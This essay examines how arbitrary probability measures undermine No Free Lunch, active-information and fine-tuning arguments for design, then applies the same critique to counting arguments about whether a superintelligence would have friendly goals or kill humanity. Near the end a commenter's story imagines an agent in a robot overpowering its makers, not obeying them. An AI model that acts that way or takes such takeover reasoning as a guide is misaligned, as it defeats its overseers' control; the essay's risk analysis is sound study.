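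Three points in a row, *a*, *b* and *c*, each have the value 0 or 1, so there are eight possible functions from points to values. Two searchers both look at *a* first and want to find a 1 on their second look. The first stays close to success, so she looks at *b* next if *a* is 1 and at *c* if *a* is 0. The second looks at *c* if *a* is 1 and at *b* if *a* is 0.

| Values at *a*, *b*, *c* | First searcher's second look | Second searcher's second look |
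|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each searcher succeeds on four of the eight functions. Olle Häggström (2005), in *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems*, gives a short proof that this always happens. Picking one of the functions at random is the same as tossing a fair coin separately for each point, so a searcher learns nothing about *b* or *c* from what she finds at *a*. He compares the theorem to looking for the ace of spades in a shuffled deck spread face down on a table, where no order of turning over the cards is better than any other.

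### Neighbouring genotypes

Dembski treated evolution as a search through DNA sequences. There are about 10¹'⁸⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ sequences up to the length of the human genome, and a blind search would almost never find one that builds a complex animal. A fitness function scores each sequence by how well an organism carrying it would survive and reproduce. The no free lunch theorem implies that evolution does no better than blind search when averaged over all fitness functions. Dembski argued that if evolution actually does better, a designer must have matched the fitness function to it.

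Häggström first answers that the average does not describe real organisms. If every fitness function were equally likely, two sequences that differ by one letter would have unrelated fitness. Changing one letter of a healthy person's DNA would then be as harmful as replacing the whole genome with random letters, and human mutation rates are high enough that we would all be dead.

Real fitness is clustered, meaning that similar sequences tend to have similar fitness. We can add clustering to the three-point example by removing the two functions in which the middle point differs from both its neighbours (0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1). The first searcher then succeeds on four of the remaining six functions, and the second on only two.

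His second answer is that clustering needs no designer, because similar causes usually have similar effects. Felsenstein and English (2015), in *Fitness surfaces and searches*, add the physical reason that interactions over long distances are weak. Changes at two places in the DNA therefore often act more or less separately, and two harmful mutations together are usually worse than either alone.

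Felsenstein and English also claim that evolution would beat random choice even without clustering. They imagine an organism with 1,000 letters of DNA that examines all 3,000 sequences one letter away and moves to the fittest, repeating this until no neighbour is fitter. In English's simulations with completely unclustered fitness, the organism typically ended up fitter than 99.98 percent of all sequences, but it had examined thousands of sequences by then. By Wolpert and Macready's theorem, a blind search that examined as many and kept the best would have done equally well, so a local search gets its advantage from clustering.

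The theorem averages over all fitness functions, including clustered ones, and a defender of Dembski might call this the fairest approach when we don't know which function is real. Häggström replies that the clustered ones get practically no weight. For example, suppose a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of 100 points in a row, and call it clustered if at most ten of the 99 pairs of neighbours differ. Only about 3 in 10¹⁷ of these functions are clustered.

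Worse, someone who starts from this average can never learn that fitness is clustered, which makes it a poor way to represent an open mind. Häggström imagines testing 1,000 pairs of neighbouring sequences, with each pair far from the others. The two fitness values in every pair are nearly equal, while different pairs mostly differ a lot. A scientist would conclude that neighbours tend to be alike. But if all functions are equally likely, the first 1,000 pairs are irrelevant to the next one, just as 1,000 tosses of a fair coin are irrelevant to the next toss.

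### The search for a search

Dembski's later version doesn't depend on averaging over fitness functions. Dembski (2006), in *The Conservation of Information*, argued that searches which beat blind search "do not magically materialize" and that someone must first search for them. He worked this out with the engineer Robert Marks. Dembski and Marks (2010), in *The Search for a Search*, measure the difficulty of a search in bits. If a blind search succeeds with probability *p*, its difficulty is −log₂ *p*. If a better search succeeds with probability *q*, they credit it with active information:

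log₂(*q*/*p*)

Their example is a grid of 16 squares with one target square in the lower right corner. A blind guess has a 1/16 chance of success, so the difficulty is 4 bits. Suppose we learn that the guess will come either from the four squares on the right or from the bottom twelve, with equal probability. The chance of success rises to 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/12 = 1/6, a gain of about 1.4 bits of active information. If the target is in the lower left corner instead, the same two options give a chance of only 1/24, and the active information is negative, because raising the chance of guessing some squares lowers the chance of guessing others.

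Dembski and Marks then treat the search itself as something to be found. They describe a search only by its probability of ending on each of the 16 squares, and they weight all sets of 16 probabilities evenly. The share of searches that hit the target with probability *q* or more is then (1 − *q*)¹⁵.

| Required chance of success | Active information | Share of searches that achieve it | Difficulty of finding one |
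|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1 bit | About 1 in 7 | 2.9 bits |
| 1/4 | 2 bits | About 1 in 75 | 6.2 bits |
| 1/2 | 3 bits | 1 in 32,768 | 15 bits |

A blind guess at the square has a difficulty of only 4 bits, but finding a search that succeeds half the time has a difficulty of 15 bits. Dembski and Marks prove that, in general, the difficulty of finding a good search grows exponentially with the active information the search must supply. In *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID ... or something else (part 2)*, Felsenstein (2009) quotes a reply to critics in which Dembski concluded that evolution's need for information points to "information sources beyond evolution" and so indirectly to a designer.

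Dembski and Marks later proved, with Winston Ewert, that at most a fraction *p*/*q* of searches succeed with probability *q* or more, where *p* is the chance that a blind guess succeeds. If more than *p*/*q* of them did, the average chance of success over all searches would be higher than *p*. The mathematics is correct, but it assumes that searches are on average no better than a blind guess. The argument relies on this assumption, which follows from weighting all searches evenly.

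Felsenstein and English point out that this collection of searches is odd because it includes processes that ignore fitness and processes that seek out the least fit organisms. Any population in which fitter organisms leave more offspring is already a rare exception in the collection, though we don't need a designer to explain why healthy animals have more young than animals that die early.

### Does ignorance justify equal weights?

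Dembski and Marks defend the even weighting with the principle of indifference, which they call Bernoulli's principle of insufficient reason. They wrote a separate paper on this defence, which Dembski (2009) announced on his blog in *New Dembski-Marks Paper*. According to a commenter there, they avoid the problem of changing variables by considering only finite lists. This works for relabelling, since 52 equally likely cards remain equally likely whatever we call them. But we still have to choose which list to use, a problem that also arose for lists of the outcomes an AI might want.

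The statistician Peter Olofsson raised a more basic objection in the comments. Dembski and Marks had illustrated the principle with a well-shuffled deck, but knowing that a deck has been shuffled is knowing a great deal, because shuffling makes every position of the ace equally likely. If Olofsson said only that he had a deck in his hand, it might be in its original order, or he might have arranged it for a trick. In his view, Dembski and Marks had confused not knowing where the ace is with not knowing how the cards were arranged.

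Häggström makes the same objection in the title of his second paper, *Uniform distribution is a model assumption* (2007). Equal probabilities describe a particular kind of world, and we need evidence to tell whether ours is of that kind. He illustrates the point with pictures in *How objective is objective Bayesianism and how Bayesian?* If every arrangement of black and white dots is equally likely, a large picture is almost certain to look plain grey. Nobody expects an unknown photograph to look like that, however little they know about it. *Another smackdown of Dembski & Marks* (2009) quotes a blogger who concludes more generally that scientists judge an assumption by how well it describes and predicts, not by how far it departs from equal probabilities.

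Treating departures from equal probabilities as a sign of intelligence is also a problem, because every uneven process favours some outcomes and so has active information about them. A commenter on Dembski's announcement asked whether every uneven distribution must then have an intelligent source. Stones roll downhill far more often than up, and on this reasoning that tendency would need an intelligent source.

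### Weighting the ways of weighting minds

In 2026 people had much the same argument about AI in the comments on the online post *counting arguments in ai safety*. The post, by the critic who compared sparing humanity to having legs, used Bertrand's paradox to argue that the share of friendly goals depends on what we choose to count. A commenter replied that this "just kicks the problem one level up", because even if we don't know the right way to spread probability over minds, almost none of the many possible ways give a large share to minds that value human happiness. The critic called this "a counting argument about counting arguments" and thought it had the same weakness.

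The commenter then gave the example of a language model with a quadrillion layers, far larger than any today. Of all the possible settings of its weights, the commenter said, some would produce a superintelligence, but only a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly. To make friendly ones likely, someone would have to build "very specific information" into the probabilities. The commenter did not mention Dembski and Marks, but this is their argument with friendly goals as the target.

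The post is right that "almost none of them" has no definite meaning until somebody chooses how much weight to give each way of weighting minds. Suppose there are 16 kinds of goal and one is friendly. If we weight all sets of probabilities evenly, as Dembski and Marks did for their grid, only 1 in 32,768 gives friendly goals a chance of at least half. But the average chance over all the sets is 1/16, the same as we get by counting the 16 goals, so weighting sets of probabilities instead of goals has changed nothing. Suppose instead that training is equally likely to favor no kind of goal or to produce friendly goals nine times in ten. The chance of friendly goals is then about 48 percent, and neither this figure nor 1/16 comes from the number of possible minds.

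But the commenter is right that a process with no connection to human beings would be very unlikely to produce an AI that cares about them, and it would be strange to deny this just because nobody has agreed on a measure. The commenter said that if we refuse to make such judgements, we can't even call it unlikely that a superintelligence will devote itself to some absurd hobby. The author accepted that we should be uncertain about almost any motive before we know how an AI is made, but said that what we know about AI companies makes the absurd hobby unlikely.

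In AI, unlike in biology, everyone agrees that there are designers. Dembski and Marks write that programmers who understand a problem typically supply the active information in a search. AI developers supply an enormous amount of information about people through human writing and human ratings. So the fact that friendly goals require such information is no reason to expect failure. However, the information might shape what an AI knows and does without giving it the goals its developers want.

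The commenter put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹, rising to roughly 20 percent for one first trained on human data and perhaps 50 percent after further training. The commenter said these were the first numbers that came to mind. The starting figure has little effect on the final estimate, which comes almost entirely from beliefs about training. If the first figure had been 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, the commenter would presumably still have ended up near 50 percent.

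The commenter proposed a bet to show that everyone has some probability in mind. The player, imagined to be in a world that the AI can't harm, wins a billion dollars if superintelligence spares humanity and pays one cent if it doesn't. Refusing seems absurd, but accepting requires only a belief that the chance of survival is above about 1 in 100 billion. The author would accept lopsided bets like this one and decline bets near even odds, which is consistent for someone who thinks the evidence supports only a wide range of probabilities.

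The two came closer to agreement. The commenter compared a counting argument to noticing that a mole is growing and has blurred edges, which is worrying even before a doctor examines it. The author agreed that counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how AIs are actually trained. However, a growing mole is worrying because doctors have seen how many similar moles turned out, and nobody has a record like that for superintelligences.

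### Where the regress stops

Once we can observe a process, we no longer need to know how rare it is among all possible processes. A gambler who has seen a loaded die land on six in half of several hundred throws can estimate the chance of a six on the next throw without knowing what share of all possible dice are loaded. Biologists can likewise measure how often mutations occur and what they do. Another commenter on Dembski's announcement pointed out that the mechanisms of evolution are just the ones we have, and that nothing picked them from a list of every conceivable mechanism.

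Someone can still ask why the laws of nature allow evolution to work. Felsenstein and English regard that as a question for cosmologists. Wein (2002), in *Not a Free Lunch But a Box of Chocolates*, concludes that without the misapplied theorems, this part of Dembski's case is just the old fine-tuning argument. That argument would then require a probability measure over possible laws, which is even harder to justify than one over the values of a single constant. However the question about the laws is answered, evolution is no less likely to produce complex life under the laws we have.

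The same reasoning applies to AI training methods already in use. The number of possible training methods doesn't affect what these methods do. Developers can run them many times and see how the resulting systems behave, although behaviour is an imperfect guide to goals.

It helps less with a very powerful AI that developers might build by a method nobody has tried. A forecast then depends on which methods they may use and how well each would work. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that they will use a method much like today's, that tests justify an 80 percent chance of friendly goals if they do, and that we know nothing about the alternatives. The overall chance of friendly goals is then between 56 percent, if the alternatives always fail, and 86 percent, if they always succeed. If the chance of a familiar method is only 10 percent, the range widens to between 8 and 98 percent. These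 figures are invented, but they show that we can give a range instead of estimating the alternatives' chance of success by counting possible methods.

The forecast therefore depends on how similar the new method will be to those people have tested. Häggström's thousand pairs are good evidence that the next two neighbours will be alike, but they are poor evidence about a distant sequence because the pairs differed greatly from one another. In biology we can count the letters that separate two sequences and test whether close ones behave alike, but we have no such scale for training methods. Making a network a thousand times larger may take only a few changes to the code, and it could matter more than rewriting half of the training data.

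## What changes when the outcome is predicted instead of observed?

The fine-tuning and evolution arguments are about what best explains a known result, while the argument about AI goals is a forecast of what an untried training method will produce. Explaining a result and forecasting one require different probabilities, so an arbitrary measure causes different problems in each case.

### Comparing explanations

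We can compare two explanations of a known fact by asking how probable each would have made it. For fine-tuning, this gives the likelihood ratio

*P*(life | design) / *P*(life | chance)

If the ratio is above 1, life is evidence for design over chance, and a higher ratio means stronger evidence. If a designer would make a life-permitting universe half the time and one would arise by chance one time in a million, the ratio is 500,000.

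To decide whether to believe in a designer, we have to multiply the likelihood ratio by the odds we gave design before considering the evidence. The philosopher David Manley, in *Fine-Tuning and Confirmation Theory*, gives the example of Jones, who wins a lottery. Jones was far more likely to win if somebody rigged the lottery for Jones, yet we rarely suspect this. Suppose there are ten million tickets, one lottery in a thousand is rigged, and a cheat is equally likely to favour any ticket holder. Before the draw, the probability that the lottery was rigged for Jones was 1 in 10 billion. Jones's win has a likelihood ratio of ten million, which raises that probability to about 1 in 1,000. That was already the probability that the lottery was rigged for someone, so we have no more reason to suspect cheating than we had before.

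The tornado argument can take the same form. The tiny probability that random assembly would produce complex organisms then counts in favour of any process that makes them more likely, including natural selection.

A likelihood ratio doesn't require an exact probability. If a designer would produce life half the time and we know only that chance would do so less than one time in a thousand, the ratio favors design by more than 500 to 1. But if we can't define the probability of life by chance, we can't put an upper limit on it either, so the normalizability problem remains.

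The mind-space argument is about an outcome we haven't observed yet. Its conclusion is a probability, so it depends on how likely friendly goals are under the process that will actually produce the AI. Suppose we think there is a 10 percent chance that training is no better than a random draw from mind space, and a 90 percent chance that it produces friendly goals seven times in ten. The table shows how much the friendly share of mind space matters before and after we see the result.

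| Chance of friendly goals in a random draw | Forecast of friendly goals | Probability that training was a random draw, once we know the AI is friendly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63.01% | About 1 in 6,300 |
| 1 in a trillion | 63.00% | About 1 in 6.3 trillion |

Making the target a billion times smaller hardly changes the forecast, but it makes observing a friendly AI far stronger evidence against a random draw. The forecast depends heavily on the target's size only if we are already nearly sure that training is like a random draw, and then doubts about the measure undermine the whole forecast.

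### The firing squad

A net with holes ten centimetres wide catches only large fish, so a catch of large fish is not evidence about whether the lake also contains small ones. An observation selection effect is a similar bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that such an effect undermines the fine-tuning argument. In Fumagalli's account of Sober's reasoning, people can exist only where the constants permit life, so anyone who observes the constants will find that they permit life, whether they arose by design or by chance. Once we take our existence as given, both probabilities in the ratio are 1, so the observation favours neither hypothesis.

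John Leslie's best-known reply is a story about a firing squad. Fifty expert marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and all of them miss. The prisoner could reason that he would not be wondering about this if they had hit him, and conclude that there is nothing to explain. Leslie thought the prisoner should suspect that they missed on purpose. If each marksman misses one shot in a hundred when trying to hit, the chance that all fifty miss is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, while a plan to spare the prisoner would make his survival almost certain.

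The comparison is imperfect because the prisoner was alive before the shots and could have worked out his chances then, whereas nobody was around before the constants had their values. One of Manley's examples avoids this problem. A woman knows that her parents conceived her in their first year together. She then learns that they had tossed a coin at the start of that year and agreed to use birth control all year if it landed heads. Suppose a couple has a 5 percent chance of conceiving in a year with birth control and an 85 percent chance without it. A neighbour who knew about the agreement and the pregnancy would conclude that there was a 94 percent chance the coin had landed tails. The woman should surely agree, although she could never have observed that her parents had failed to conceive her.

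Manley therefore recommends using the probabilities we would have assigned if we had not known that we existed. Those probabilities are hard to specify exactly, but the example gives good reason to think that Sober's objection fails and that our existence can be evidence about what caused it.

Fumagalli instead replies that the relevant evidence is the discovery that few values of the constants permit life, not the fact that the actual values do. Physicists could have discovered that life was possible across a wide range of values. Fumagalli notes that by 2019 Sober himself accepted that a selection effect does not undermine this discovery.

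But the discovery does not automatically favour a designer. In another of Manley's examples, a man wonders whether his parents took a fertility drug, and then learns that they were using birth control, which the drug would have cancelled out. Suppose one couple in ten takes the drug, and that couples using birth control have a 90 percent chance of conceiving with the drug and a 5 percent chance without it. His birth is much more likely if his parents took the drug, but people hardly ever combine the drug with birth control. If one in a thousand couples on the drug uses birth control, compared with half of other couples, the probability that his parents took the drug is about 0.4 percent.

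In the same way, we need to ask whether a designer who wanted life would choose laws that make life so sensitive to the constants. Manley points out that a designer might not need biological life, since a God who wanted company could create minds without bodies. If such laws are much less likely under design than under chance, discovering that life is this sensitive could make design less probable.

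None of this gives us a reason to discount a forecast. Before the marksmen fire, the prisoner should expect to die. He can think about the matter afterwards only if he survives, but that doesn't improve his chances. Similarly, anyone who looks back on the first superintelligence will know that it didn't kill everyone, but this doesn't make survival any more likely now.

A selection effect can still bias the evidence used in a forecast. Humanity has survived every technology it has invented, but if one had killed everybody, nobody would be here to count it. By Leslie's reasoning, this record is still some evidence that technologies are usually safe, because survival was more likely if they were. Tests of today's AIs are easier to interpret, since people survive the failures and can record them.

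### Does fine-tuning call for an explanation?

Fumagalli sorts the objections to fine-tuning arguments into five groups. He thinks the objections defeat some versions of the argument, but that none justifies dismissing fine-tuning as a coincidence.

| Objection | Fumagalli's reply |
|---|---|
| Nobody can justify a probability for the constants. | Physical theory can limit their range, and a rough comparison of probabilities is enough. |
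| Observers could only have found constants that permit life. | The evidence is the narrowness of the life-permitting range, which physicists did not expect. |
| Everything complicated depends on many exact conditions, even a pebble. | Intelligent life has a significance that pebbles lack, and some improbable events are much more likely if something besides chance is at work. |
| Every explanation has to stop somewhere. | This doesn't show that it should stop at fine-tuning. |
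| Nobody can test the alternatives to chance. | The lack of evidence for them may be due to our own limitations, and there is no clear evidence for chance either. |

Fumagalli uses the example of a monkey typing the first canto of Dante's *Inferno*, 5,020 letters by his count, to show when an improbable event needs explaining. Every other string of that length is just as improbable if the monkey hits keys at random. But a person who interfered would be much more likely to produce Dante than gibberish, so we should look for an explanation other than chance.

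Fumagalli argues that we should accept some explanation other than chance, because fine-tuning would be much more probable on such an explanation. He leaves open whether that explanation is a designer, a multiverse or some future physical theory. But as the lottery example shows, the alternative also has to be credible to begin with. Fumagalli acknowledges this in a note about a die that lands on six ten times in a row. A loaded die would explain the sixes, and so would an invisible magician who wanted them, but only the loaded die is plausible. We know that loaded dice exist, but we have no comparable experience of what produces universes. Fine-tuning may therefore give us good reason to look for an explanation, but not to feel sure that there is one.

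It is hard to find an equivalent conclusion about AI, because nobody has yet observed a superintelligence with friendly goals. The closest equivalent is that if such an AI appeared, it would be unreasonable to attribute its goals to luck. Many people who expect a friendly AI would agree, because they expect training to be the explanation. It is fair to ask them how training would produce friendly goals rather than just friendly behaviour, but asking this is different from predicting that no friendly AI will appear.

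### When no probability is defined

In a 2010 paper that Fumagalli quotes, the philosopher John Norton warned against treating a lack of support for a claim as support for its negation. Physical theories give no reason to expect either the constants' actual values or any others. Norton thought expressing this neutrality as a low probability could lead people to demand an explanation when none was needed.

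The same mistake is easy to make about AI. Someone who knows nothing about how an AI will get its goals might divide the possible goals into 1,000 kinds, one of them friendly, and give each kind equal probability. They would seem 99.9 percent sure that the AI will be unfriendly, but that figure would only reflect how they had divided the goals. If the probability of friendly goals is undefined, we have no basis for either alarm or reassurance.

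*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends describing uncertainty in a way that keeps ignorance separate from evidence. Lohn suggests replacing "P(doom)", a popular name for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, with two numbers. "Belief" measures the strength of the evidence for a claim, and "plausibility" is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

If we have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, we know that between one and four of its sides have a star. Our Belief that the next roll will show a star is therefore 1/6, and the Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between these numbers comes from the three sides we haven't seen. Someone who assumed that the hidden sides were like the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3, but we couldn't tell from that number alone how much of it was guesswork.

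Lohn shows that two people could both put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent and mean very different things. One might have strong evidence on both sides, with a weight of 0.25 for catastrophe and 0.75 against. The other might have almost no evidence, with weights of 0.001 and 0.003 and the remaining 0.996 assigned to ignorance. The ratio is the same, but new evidence would change the second person's estimate much more easily.

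If we knew only that mind space was vast and varied, friendly goals would have a Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 1, and so would unfriendly goals. Evidence about training could narrow that range. But two numbers can be less useful than one when somebody has to act, and a range from 0 to 1 gives no guidance.

### What a bet reveals

The 2026 dispute over weighting minds was partly about whether anyone can avoid having a probability. One side said that knowing nothing about a question doesn't justify assigning it even odds, and suggested that this might be a case of "Knightian uncertainty", which can't be expressed as a probability. The other side replied that anyone who accepts a bet on the outcome, such as one that would win them a billion dollars or lose them one cent, reveals a probability.

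Accepting that bet reveals only a very low minimum. To learn more, we could ask at what prices someone would buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if humanity survives, assuming the money is useful whatever happens. A person who thinks survival is 70 percent likely should buy the ticket for less than $70 and sell it for more. A more uncertain person might buy it only below $20, sell it only above $90, and refuse to trade in between, as the critic of counting arguments proposed to do near even odds.

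This refusal can mean missing a guaranteed profit. Suppose someone offers the uncertain person the survival ticket for $40, then a ticket worth $100 if humanity dies out, also for $40. The person can't be sure the second ticket is worth more than $10, so they turn down both. Together the tickets would have cost $80 and paid $100 whatever happened. The person would presumably accept if they saw both offers at once, but real decisions often come one at a time.

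Some decisions also can't be avoided. A government that can't decide whether to ban a dangerous training run has in effect allowed it for now. The defender of betting is right that we have to act somehow, and that our actions will be consistent with some probabilities and not others. But a price that someone names under pressure is not evidence about AI. If I toss a coin to decide whether to buy a ticket, my purchase is not evidence about humanity's prospects. We can't get the missing measure over minds from bets, even if they show how a person will act under uncertainty.

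### The burden of proof

Perhaps the size of mind space is better used to decide who has the burden of proof. A commenter on the post *distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* argued that it should fall on people who say AI will be fine by default. The commenter saw the early arguments about mind space as a reply to people who believed that a sufficiently intelligent AI would automatically be good, or would harm people only if it hated them or someone had programmed it to.

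The commenter compared this to a game with a many-sided die. The players first think that one symbol is bad for them, then learn that every symbol except one is bad. They should now be much more worried, even if they know the die is loaded, because they don't know which symbol it favours.

The commenter also imagined the most distant Earth-sized planet in the Milky Way. We can be confident that its map does not look like ours, even though planets are not random draws from the space of possible maps. Counting possibilities can therefore be useful. But we are confident partly because we know something about geology, and know of nothing that would make another planet's coastlines resemble ours. If engineers had spent years trying to copy Earth there, we would need to know how good they were at it.

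The post's author made a similar objection about AI, using the researcher Ben Garfinkel's example that cars have steering wheels even if most ways of putting a car together would leave the steering wheel out. The author also argued that, given our experience with earlier technology, we should expect machines to do roughly what we want. The commenter called this "reference class tennis", since we could just as well compare AI to an invasive species that displaces existing ones, or to inventions with harmful side effects.

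They also disagreed about whether most goals are dangerous. The commenter said that even modest goals, such as putting a strawberry on a plate and then doing nothing else, had turned out to be dangerous when people tried to spell them out. The author replied that a human can want to put a strawberry on a plate without causing a catastrophe, so an AI might too. The commenter answered with a story in which foolish aliens put your mind in a powerful robot and order you to move the strawberry. If you could easily overpower them and rescue your friends on Earth, you probably wouldn't obey. The story shows that an agent may have other goals that matter more to it than its instructions, but not that every agent does. The commenter eventually conceded that people may have become more worried than the early arguments justified.

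Part of the disagreement is over what "by default" means. If it means that nobody tries to make an AI friendly, friendly goals would need some special explanation. If it means that developers continue with roughly their present methods, we have to look at how well those methods work. The size of mind space is a reason to ask for evidence that they work, but we can't use it to judge how strong the existing evidence is.

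Another reason to put the burden of proof on developers doesn't depend on mind space. Because a mistake could kill people, regulators expect a drug company to show that a new medicine is safe, and they don't need to know what share of all possible molecules is poisonous. The case for asking the same of AI developers is stronger if a mistake could kill everyone. But rejecting a drug for lack of evidence doesn't show that it is harmful.
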